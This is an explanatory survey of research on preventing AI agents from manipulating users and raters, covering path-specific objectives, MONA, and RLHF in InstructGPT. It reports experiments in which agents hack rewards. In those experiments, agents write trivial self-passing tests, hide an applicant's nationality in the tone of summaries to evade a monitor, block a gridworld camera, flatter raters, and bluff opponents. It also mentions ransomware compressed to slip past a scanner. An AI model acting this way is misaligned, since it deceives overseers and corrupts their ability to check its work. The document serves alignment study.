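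Farquhar and colleagues describe several older designs as path-specific objectives with different defaults. The designs closely match this description, but the differences affect what each one protects against.

They classify the recommender redesign by Everitt and colleagues, which predicts clicks from a user's original preferences, as a fixed state. How well that describes it depends on when the designer fixes the preferences. The general method fixes the present state at each decision, so the state is up to date. A preference model frozen once, before training, keeps using the original preferences. If a user takes up chess for reasons unrelated to the recommender, the frozen model still predicts their clicks as if they didn't play. The version in Carey's thesis is instead a policy baseline, because it rewards the clicks that users would give if they had seen inert posts that don't change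 their preferences.

Scoring future outcomes with today's reward function also holds a state fixed, but updates it at each step. However, this matches only the TI-ignoring agent. The TI-considering agent has a reason to avoid correction because its action can affect outcomes through the later reward function, and a path-specific objective would have excluded that path.

A counterfactual reward function uses a policy baseline, the safe policy π_safe. It scores the states that the agent's actions would really lead to, using the reward function that would have resulted from π_safe. A path-specific objective instead scores the states that would follow from those actions if the delicate state developed by default. The two agree if the delicate state can't directly affect the rest of the world, which the counterfactual design assumes. They disagree in the ice cream example, where the person's position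 determines whether the short way is open. A design that applied an untampered standard to the real outcome would still give 10 points for the ice cream after the agent had barged. The counterfactual world also splits from the real one at the start of the episode and never rejoins it, whereas a path-specific objective starts again from the present at every decision.

Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own and the default action is sampled separately. The arithmetic fits this description exactly, because the query action receives its own approval plus the corruption caused by the taken action. That sum is the reward the query action would get if the delicate state had developed as it did after the taken action.

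With the other defaults, the agent carries out the action that receives the score, and the designer works out what the default would have done to the delicate state. In decoupled approval, the agent carries out the default, and the rater imagines the action that receives the score. The designer therefore doesn't need to simulate the delicate state, because carrying out the default produces it, but the rater has to judge an action the agent didn't take.

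Decoupled approval also breaks the rule that the default must not depend on the current policy. Uesato and colleagues have their own proofs, which cover corruption that affects all queries equally. Outside that case, it is a weakness that the default changes with the policy. If flattery adds 10 points only to ratings of flattery, it gets the higher average rating once the agent flatters more than 10% of the time, as in the earlier example of tampering. The query has no effect on the rater, so there is no incentive to control the rater's standards, yet training still moves towards flattery because the default corrupts the rater whenever it happens to be flattery.

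A fixed default policy that never flatters would leave the rater uncorrupted, and honest work would score higher than flattery. But in decoupled approval the agent has to carry out the default during training, so it would learn only about situations the safe policy leads to. It would lose the advantage of asking for feedback on the situations its own policy leads to.

### A recommender that changed its users anyway

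The most realistic test by Farquhar and colleagues uses a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation samples users, drawing loyal types more often, and a small neural network picks an article type for each user. A user's preference for an article type is the probability that they click on it. A click gives the network a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever the network shows them.

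The networks learn by gradient descent for 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, the simulation replaces the worst networks with copies of the best, a procedure called *population-based training*. A network is more likely to be copied if its users have become easier to predict. By default, the networks therefore encourage predictable users to use the platform more and to develop even more predictable tastes.

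Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a platform may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change tastes. They then changed the score that decides which networks the simulation copies. In one version, they calculated it from users' starting preferences (a fixed state). In another, they used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations (a policy baseline). In the third, they assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step (a state baseline).

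Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. Training took less than 15% longer.

Krueger and colleagues tried a different remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each network to a different group of users at every step so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it causes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each network returns to the same group after a fixed number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. In their experiments, context swapping slowed learning at first, and users' preferences drifted less, but later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

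None of the path-specific versions stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation become more interested in anything they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing people the same topics. It does this to get clicks from their existing interests, and strengthens those interests as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if side effects like this are unlikely to be bad. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if you fumble with it at random or use it as a mallet. They also compare it to a program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants the files gone. Removing an agent's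 incentive to influence a delicate state helps only with deliberate influence, so it makes the agent safe only if the state can also withstand accidental influence.

The simulated users were unstable by design. Whether real people are stable is an empirical question, and instability is easier to show than stability because a single harmful side effect is enough. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be reasonable to assume for a reward function on an isolated computer, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also describe a user whose present views make them most interested in content that would radicalize them. A recommender that scores everything by those views would recommend that content.

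A designer worried about such side effects can instead use an *impact measure*, which penalizes any movement of the delicate state away from a baseline. But the delicate state then affects the reward, so the agent has an incentive to control it. A recommender, for example, would have an incentive to keep a user from taking up a new hobby. Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is deliberate manipulation and other changes are acceptable. He recommends impact measures when designers know how the state should behave and want the agent to defend it, for example against content creators trying to draw users into political extremism.

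### The sword and the mace

Side effects are at least untargeted, but Armstrong and Gorman argue that a counterfactual objective can also leave the manipulation itself in place, as precisely targeted as before.

Their example is an algorithm that picks opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns money when players buy items. It can match a newcomer with a skilled player who uses an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, concludes that the weapon was the reason, and buys it. To prevent this, a designer treats the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate. The algorithm must then predict purchases as if that ranking had not changed.

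Suppose the algorithm can match a newcomer against an opponent with a plain longsword or one with a flashy sword that is equally good but costs more. Losing to either opponent teaches the newcomer that swords are useful, but losing to the one with the flashy sword also makes the newcomer overrate it. With the ranking reset to its original value, the algorithm predicts that the newcomer will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

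Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Watching a mace in action teaches the newcomer how to use one, so the player's skills and ranking change together. In the algorithm's data, everyone who has learned to use a mace also overrates it. Two explanations fit these data equally well:

- Players buy the mace because they rank it highly. Resetting the ranking then changes the prediction to the cheaper sword.
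- Players buy the mace because they know how to use it. Resetting the ranking then changes nothing, and the algorithm goes on choosing opponents with maces.

The objective requires a prediction about players who have learned to use the mace but kept their original ranking, and the algorithm has never encountered such a player. If it does encounter a few, they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm might then treat all players as if they were that artist.

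The proof that the incentive is gone still holds, but it assumes that the designer calculates the reward from the true causal model. A trained network estimates the reward from data, and it can use any variable that normally changes with the delicate state. An assistant that must ignore Hugh's mood could still learn that friendly messages from Hugh precede high ratings. If flattery produces friendly messages, the assistant will flatter him.

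Replying to the post, one of the researchers behind the incentive diagrams agreed that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive over it. They had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, since the agent can learn to behave "as if it was specifically manipulating X".

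Another reply gives a case in which the method does help. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a visitor who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Visitors have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but those who see it then click on every later panda post. Five panda suggestions therefore bring an average of 2 clicks, and five cat suggestions bring about 0.97. An ordinary recommender shows pandas, because the change in the visitor's tastes makes up for the lower chance of a first click. A recommender that ignores changes of opinion calculates with a 40% chance of a click on every panda post, or about 0.66 clicks in total, so it shows cats.

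The game's designer could also hold the player's skills at their default, along with any other variable that might stand in for the ranking. But fixing each variable removes information the algorithm legitimately uses to predict purchases. A separate comment on the post points out that choosing opponents at random would be an easier way to weaken the algorithm's ability to maximize purchases.

### What the designer has to know

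Path-specific objectives require much more knowledge than decoupled approval. The designer must draw a causal diagram and choose its variables, which is hard outside a simulation. For example, the designer may have to decide whether a user's trust in an assistant is part of their mood, part of their beliefs, or separate from both. If the designer leaves an influence out of the diagram, the objective still includes it.

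The designer must also be able to observe the delicate state. This is possible when the state is a person's position in a gridworld, but a user's beliefs can't be observed directly. Recommenders usually work from clicks, and one user's clicks are too few to infer their original opinions accurately. Pooling data from many users helps, but most of them have already seen recommendations, and training only on users who have each seen one post would discard most of the data.

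Even with perfect observation, experiments can't measure the objective beyond a single step. If Hugh's assistant finishes the report today, tomorrow's tasks become easier, which should count, and Hugh cheers up, which should not. To score the action, we need tomorrow's tasks to go as if the report were finished and Hugh's mood to develop as if it were not, but no real day combines the two. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that experiments alone can't identify an effect when one variable lies on both a path we want to count and a path we want to exclude.

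In a simulator, the designer can avoid this problem by running the same random events twice, once with each action, and copying the mood from one run into the other. For real people, the designer has to assume how the two worlds are related. Carey cites work by Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and others showing that, under certain assumptions, a designer can infer users' hidden preferences from gradual shifts in their behaviour.

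Even a very inaccurate estimate of the default removes the incentive, as long as it does not depend on the action being scored. If the designer wrongly believes that Hugh's mood would be 2 by default, both answers gain 2 points and the honest one still scores higher, 5 to 3. An inaccurate estimate can still lead to a poor choice when mood and task interact, for example if Hugh only reads long answers when he is in a good mood.

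Finally, someone has to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision, and they made one in their own experiment when they let the recommender try to increase users' loyalty but not change their preferences. A critic might say that a habit of returning to a platform deserves protection too. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking users for their *meta-preferences*, or how they want their own preferences to change. The decision could then be based on what users say they want, but platforms have a financial stake in ignoring some of those wishes, and it may be unethical to respect others.

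### Preventing deception

Preventing deception is a natural use of path-specific objectives, because deception works by changing what someone else believes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested these objectives in two small games. It defines one agent as deceiving another about a claim if the first agent intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the claim, and the first does not believe it.

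In the first game, an army has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only the army knows which. It either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. Without any safeguard, it learns to defend every time. A weak army that defends gets 2 points, because the opponent takes it for a strong one and doesn't attack, while a weak army that retreats is attacked and gets 1. Bluffing raises the army's average score from 2.8 to 2.9.

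The path-specific objective removes the army's influence on the opponent's decision during training. The army's choice can then affect only the point it gets for suitable behaviour, so a weak army retreats and no longer deceives the opponent.

The second game shows that removing an influence can make a policy useless. One player sees a number, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and sends a report to another player, who bets on the number. The informed player earns something if the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more if the other player bet on the next number up. The informed player can earn something only by influencing the bet. With that influence removed, all reports are equally good, so the resulting policy isn't deceptive, but neither player learns anything.

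Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *shielding*, which starts from a policy known to be honest and adopts a better one only after checking that it doesn't deceive. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. However, shielding requires an honest policy to start from, and its check goes through every possible situation, which would be impractical in anything much larger than these games.

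The second game is more worrying for chat assistants, because their job is largely to change what people believe. If a designer treated all of a user's beliefs as delicate, an assistant would get no reward for explaining how a mortgage works. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the method rules out teaching and persuading along with deceiving. A usable version would have to distinguish beliefs an answer should change, such as how mortgages work, from beliefs it should leave alone, such as how much the rater trusts the assistant, even though a single sentence can change both.

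*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments on where deception in language models comes from, changing one feature of a situation at a time. The model's preference for deceptive answers depended on what the other party knew and on the persona and goals in the prompt. A profit-maximizing persona made the model conceal more even when concealment worked against the persona's stated goal. The experiments did not establish that the model had a deceptive objective of its own. A path-specific objective would not necessarily remove concealment that a persona in the prompt brings out.

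## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A path-specific objective ignores the effects of an action that pass through a delicate state, so the designer has to specify which state is delicate. *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, or MONA, is simpler because it ignores all later rewards. It trains each action only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. Farquhar and colleagues introduced MONA in 2025, in a paper that shares only its first author with the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives.

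MONA is designed for overseers who may not recognize bad behaviour. The MONA paper takes its example of a plan that people can't evaluate from AlphaGo, a Go program that beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling plan that wins is a good plan. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling plan with a high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people can't reliably tell which. MONA therefore gives up all baffling plans, including the good ones.

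### Where the foresight comes from

In state *s*, the two training methods favour different actions:

ordinary reinforcement learning: choose *a* to maximize r(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards
MONA: choose *a* to maximize r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Suppose a research assistant can spend a step searching the literature, which brings no immediate reward. Ordinary training reinforces the search if better-rated reports tend to follow it. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer expects it to help. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's forecasts rather than from later outcomes.

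How well such an agent performs depends on the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the total reward an optimal policy would go on to collect, MONA produces an optimal policy. If it equals what some expert would go on to collect, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. This follows from a standard theorem, because at each step the policy picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. MONA can therefore surpass the expert, which pure imitation can't. Both results assume exact forecasts and measure success by the reward as specified, so they don't guarantee good behavior if that reward is wrong.

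### What the agent can still gain by influencing

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the incentives with a causal influence diagram. The agent's action influences the current state, which determines the immediate reward and the approval and also leads to the next state. In ordinary reinforcement learning every later reward is a utility node, so paths run from the action through all later states. In MONA only the current reward and approval are utility nodes. The path criterion then gives their main theorem:

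| Variable | Incentive under ordinary training | Incentive under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and its reward | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer's approval of the current action | Not part of the objective | Yes |
| Later states and rewards | Yes | No |

As always with the path criterion, only the "no" holds whatever the numbers are.

The middle row matters most for an assistant that people rate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a rater think an action will turn out well. But MONA removes the incentive to influence the rater now in order to get better ratings for later actions.

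Suppose Hugh rates two replies in a row. As before, he thinks an honest summary is worth 7 and flattery 5, and being flattered adds 4 to his ratings. If his mood improves only after he has rated the first reply, flattery followed by a summary gets 5 + 11 = 16, while two summaries get 14, so ordinary training favours flattery in the first reply. MONA favours the summary because it compares only the ratings of the first reply, 5 and 7. But if Hugh's mood improves while he is reading the flattery, he rates it 9 straight away, and MONA reinforces flattery too.

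Flattering Hugh so that he rates the agent's next action more highly is *multi-step reward hacking*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. If the flattery is meant to raise his rating of the current action, it is *single-step reward hacking*, in which one undesired action receives a high reward. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, so a chat reply usually counts as one step, however long it is.

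MONA does not prevent single-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy in which an assistant picks individual responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. They suggest combining MONA with *scalable oversight*, a family of methods for helping people judge work they would struggle to judge alone. To help the overseer, they allow the agent to explain its action before it is rated, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely, since a misleading explanation may also earn approval.

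MONA changes which rewards an action gets credit for, but not the rewards themselves, so a bad reward for a single step remains bad. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training language models on the observed reward in text versions of simple safety gridworlds raised that reward without improving a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes made that measure worse. It concludes that standard fixes to exploration and credit assignment may not be enough.

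Farquhar and colleagues still consider it progress if only single-step hacking remains, because a sequence of actions offers more ways to cheat than one action, and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. They call this argument pragmatic, and it depends on designers keeping each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they built to make multi-step hacking possible. In the two that use language models, both methods received the same rewards. The only difference was whether training also credited the first step with the reward for the second.

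In the *test-driven development* task, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the code and earned a score equal to the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer.

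After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Cheating earned slightly more reward in this case because the honest function was eight characters longer, which increased the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

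Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. Both agents tried the cheating strategy during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it because easy tests bring no extra reward until the second step.

An agent could also cheat within the second step by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA wouldn't prevent this.

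### Loans and nationality

The second task was to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. In the first step the agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarized the application, and a frozen model penalized any reference to nationality. In the second step the agent accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. The reward was 1 if the decision matched the answer on file and −1 otherwise.

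To set the correct answers, the researchers first accepted every applicant whose income exceeded their expenses, then reversed a random 30% of the decisions, and finally made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. An agent that looks only at income and expenses is right 70% of the time and averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that knows the nationality can average 1.

Across five runs, MONA scored about 0.4, while ordinary training rose well above that. Neither agent lost more than 0.002 out of 1 for mentioning nationality. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's did not.

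The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it listed her as English.

The agent may have hidden what it was doing for reasons other than the penalty. In a later version of the paper, Farquhar and colleagues reported that they had once reversed the penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still used tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, so it rarely tried the open approach. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but not that monitoring causes them.

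The later version also examines whether the cheating took two coordinated steps. The researchers gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy gained almost as much from the slanted summaries as the agent did, so a slanted summary alone was enough. Later, the agent gained more than the copy because it had learned to read its own signals. MONA blocks both forms of cheating because the summary receives no reward from the decision that follows it.

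Another environment, an auction with two bidding agents, produced no useful comparison between ordinary training and MONA. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this but went back to competing, and they also competed under MONA.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, *Camera Dropbox*, is a four-by-four gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1 and each move subtracts 0.01, so an agent can nearly double its reward by blocking the camera's view with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first.

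Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from one step (MONA) to the whole episode. They took the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, and with longer horizons it increasingly blocked the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without cheating at some horizon. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

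MONA could have worked only because its agents never came across the cheating strategy. To test this, the researchers started from a neural network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as a network needed to learn the task from scratch. This is strong evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, at least where the approval is accurate.

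*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines this result. In the original team's released data, a network with ordinary training ended up cheating in 91.5% of episodes and doing the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath reran the simpler version of the experiment, which uses no neural network, but these percentages do not come from new training runs.

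Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, calculated as one classifier's estimate of the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour minus another's estimate of the probability that it belonged to cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The cheating classifier also needs examples that someone has labelled as cheating, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can reliably provide them.

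### Why the overseer must not wait for the outcome

The theorem requires the overseer to judge an action without seeing what it leads to. Waiting for the result might make the judgement more accurate, but it adds an arrow from later states to the approval. A path then runs from the action through those states to the reward, so the incentive to control them returns even though training still covers only one step.

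This explains the result of the earlier loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions, but the approval it received still depended on the outcome, so it learned to steer the decision-maker.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, here in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
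|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects good steps that they couldn't build on |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | May misjudge the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The agent can nudge them into completing a hack |
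| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The language-model experiments used the second kind of approval in the table, a prediction of how useful an action will be. A more accurate prediction isn't always safer. In a prediction market, for example, traders might notice that a loan summary reveals the applicant's nationality, correctly expect it to score highly, and bid up its price. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score highly.

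Showing the rater the outcome does, however, help against single-step hacking, because the rater is then harder to fool with a confident but wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with misleading answers by other means.

### When the person's preferences can change

MONA assumes that there is a right standard for the forecast. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The same person can therefore score the same event differently before and after they change.

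In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates further ones at +100. If Bob rates each step by the views he held when it began, showing him theories for *n* steps earns

−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1)

This is −100 for one step, 0 for two and 100 for three. A system therefore gains by converting him if it looks three or more steps ahead, and leaves him alone if it looks only one step ahead.

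The short horizon works here only because Bob's rating reflects his earlier views. If he rates the theories after they have persuaded him, even the first one earns +100, and a one-step system converts him. A one-step system that converts Bob by accident will also keep showing him theories, since he now rates them highly. As in Hugh's case, the result depends on whether the influence takes effect before or after the rating.

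Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows. They find it can also remove the incentive for other influence, because the losses come before the gains, as with Bob. But it can make a system ignore harm that appears later. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but erodes their trust over time, so a one-step recommender chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

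They also prove a general version of Bob's case. Suppose a single irreversible action gives a person a second reward function, and the long-run average reward is higher afterwards than it could be without the change. A system that maximizes the ratings the person gives at each moment will make the change whenever its horizon is long enough, whether or not the person would have wanted it.

MONA's approval can supply some of the foresight that a plain one-step recommender lacks, because an overseer who expects clickbait to erode trust can give it a low score. But when preferences change, a good forecast doesn't settle which preferences to judge by. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An overseer would approve of pushing him into poetry if they went by his present ambition, but not if they went by his later feelings.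 Freezing Derek's original reward function doesn't keep the system from influencing him, because satisfying his ambition changes him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including one-step optimization, and find that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

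### The price, and when to pay it

A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training, since it doesn't maximize the total. This made the agent better in the coding task, where the measured reward was misleading, but it would make the agent worse if the reward were accurate. For example, MONA would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's famous move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

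In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too low-stakes to justify its drawbacks. They recommended first monitoring systems more closely and fixing the reward whenever someone noticed a hack. They expected this to stop working once systems could cheat in ways people couldn't detect or correct. Until then, they thought MONA could be useful where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the designer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

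The MONA paper warns that training can teach an agent to evade monitors. In its example, an agent discovers that it can make money with ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. If the scanner's verdict feeds into ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression earns no reward unless it looks useful to the overseer. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

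Even with perfect optimization, an agent trained with MONA could still carry out a multi-step hack. Steps that each look good to the overseer might happen to set one up, so that the agent only has to find the last step. Like any method that only removes an incentive, MONA may also leave in place a goal of cheating that the model picked up elsewhere.

The designer also has to choose the size of a step. It should be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it and the overseer can judge it. Farquhar and colleagues give a single turn of dialogue as an example of a natural step, but one turn can contain a whole persuasive argument.

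## Which conditions did chat training with separate raters meet?

A formal guarantee protects a chat assistant's users only if the assistant's training met the guarantee's conditions. InstructGPT, an OpenAI assistant model, is a good test case because the people who rated its responses were mostly not the people who had asked for them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in detail.

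Customers typed most of the prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on their data. The researchers kept at most 200 prompts per customer and removed personal details. Labelers wrote the prompts for the first models, because customers had rarely sent instructions to the older GPT-3 models.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The training had three steps:

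1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model.
3. The policy responded to about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored the responses. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the policy to raise its scores. No person rated anything in this step.

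The reward model takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a number r(*x*, *y*). A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. For each pair, let *y_w* be the response the contractor preferred and *y_l* the other. Training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(*x*, *y_w*) − r(*x*, *y_l*))

where σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

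In the third step, the policy π earns

r(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*))

where π_SFT is the model from the first step and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from it. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment: it presents one prompt, takes one response, pays the reward and ends the episode. The final models also practised ordinary text prediction during this step, so that they would not lose other skills.

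### What has changed since

The basic design of RLHF is still in use. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique for aligning a pretrained language model with human goals, and *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes the same sequence of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimizing with PPO. But developers have varied who does the rating, how often they retrain and how many optimization steps they run.

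Anthropic's early assistant differed from InstructGPT on the first point. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes crowdworkers who chatted with the model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two responses, chose the more helpful one and continued the conversation from there. These paid raters were therefore also the users. Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy roughly every week and put the new models in the same interface.

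Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It replaces r(*x*, *y*) in the comparison loss with β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)), where π_ref is the starting model. This trains the policy directly on the raters' choices. Hahm and colleagues say that DPO implicitly optimizes the same objective as PPO.

Developers have also become interested in training on ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give three reasons in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*: these ratings are free, user satisfaction serves the developer's commercial interests, and a model can adapt to each person's tastes. They also note that developers train frontier models on simulated human feedback, in which an AI system does the rating.

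Finally, training has begun to optimise over horizons longer than one response. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues cited this trend as a motivation for MONA.

### Four routes from a response to a score

In 2023 Carroll and colleagues wrote that no existing work applied causal influence diagrams to language models. The MONA paper has since used one to compare short-sighted and ordinary training, but its diagram has no separate nodes for the user, the rater and the reward model. The diagram below is reconstructed from the published training procedures. It does not appear in any source, and the conclusions drawn from it are inferences.

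The decision node is the response, and the utility node is the score that training maximizes. Four routes could connect them:

| Route | Arrows | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | response → score | Open, as intended |
| User's later state | response → user's mood, beliefs or habits → rating → score | Closed, because users gave no ratings |
| Rater's reading | response → rater's mood or beliefs → ranking → reward model → score | Open in step 2, closed in step 3 |
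| Next round of data | response → new rankings → new reward model → later scores | Open when training repeats |

During PPO, nobody reads the policy's responses and the reward model doesn't change, so a response can affect its score only through the first route. By the path criterion, the policy therefore has no instrumental control incentive on any rater's mood. A diagram of this step alone would show no problem with InstructGPT.

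That would be a mistake, for the same reason as with the network that learned to predict Hugh's ratings. If a confident tone led contractors to prefer an answer in step 2, that tone earns a high score in step 3, even though no contractor is present.

Earlier InstructGPT models could also have weakly influenced training through their users. Customers typed many of the training prompts while using those models, so the responses they saw could have affected what they asked next. This would have changed only which prompts entered the training set, and training did not reward a response for making its user easier to please.

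### The conditions one by one

| Condition | InstructGPT | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No route through the user | Met | Contractors rated responses to other people's prompts |
| One response per episode | Met | The episode ended after one response |
| A judge fixed during the update | Met within a round | PPO used a finished reward model, but developers could retrain it between rounds |
| An independently drawn query | Unmet | Contractors rated the same responses they had just read |
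| Corruption independent of the query | Partly met | Rankings cancel a general change of mood, but not influence that favours one response |
| Accurate approval | Partly met | Contractors agreed fairly often, but lacked context and could not always foresee consequences |

Using separate raters removes many of the incentives to influence users. Training could not reward InstructGPT for making customers dependent on it, lowering their standards or simplifying their wants, because none of these would change a contractor's ranking. The assistant might still do these things as a side effect, so Farquhar and colleagues also require a delicate state to be stable.

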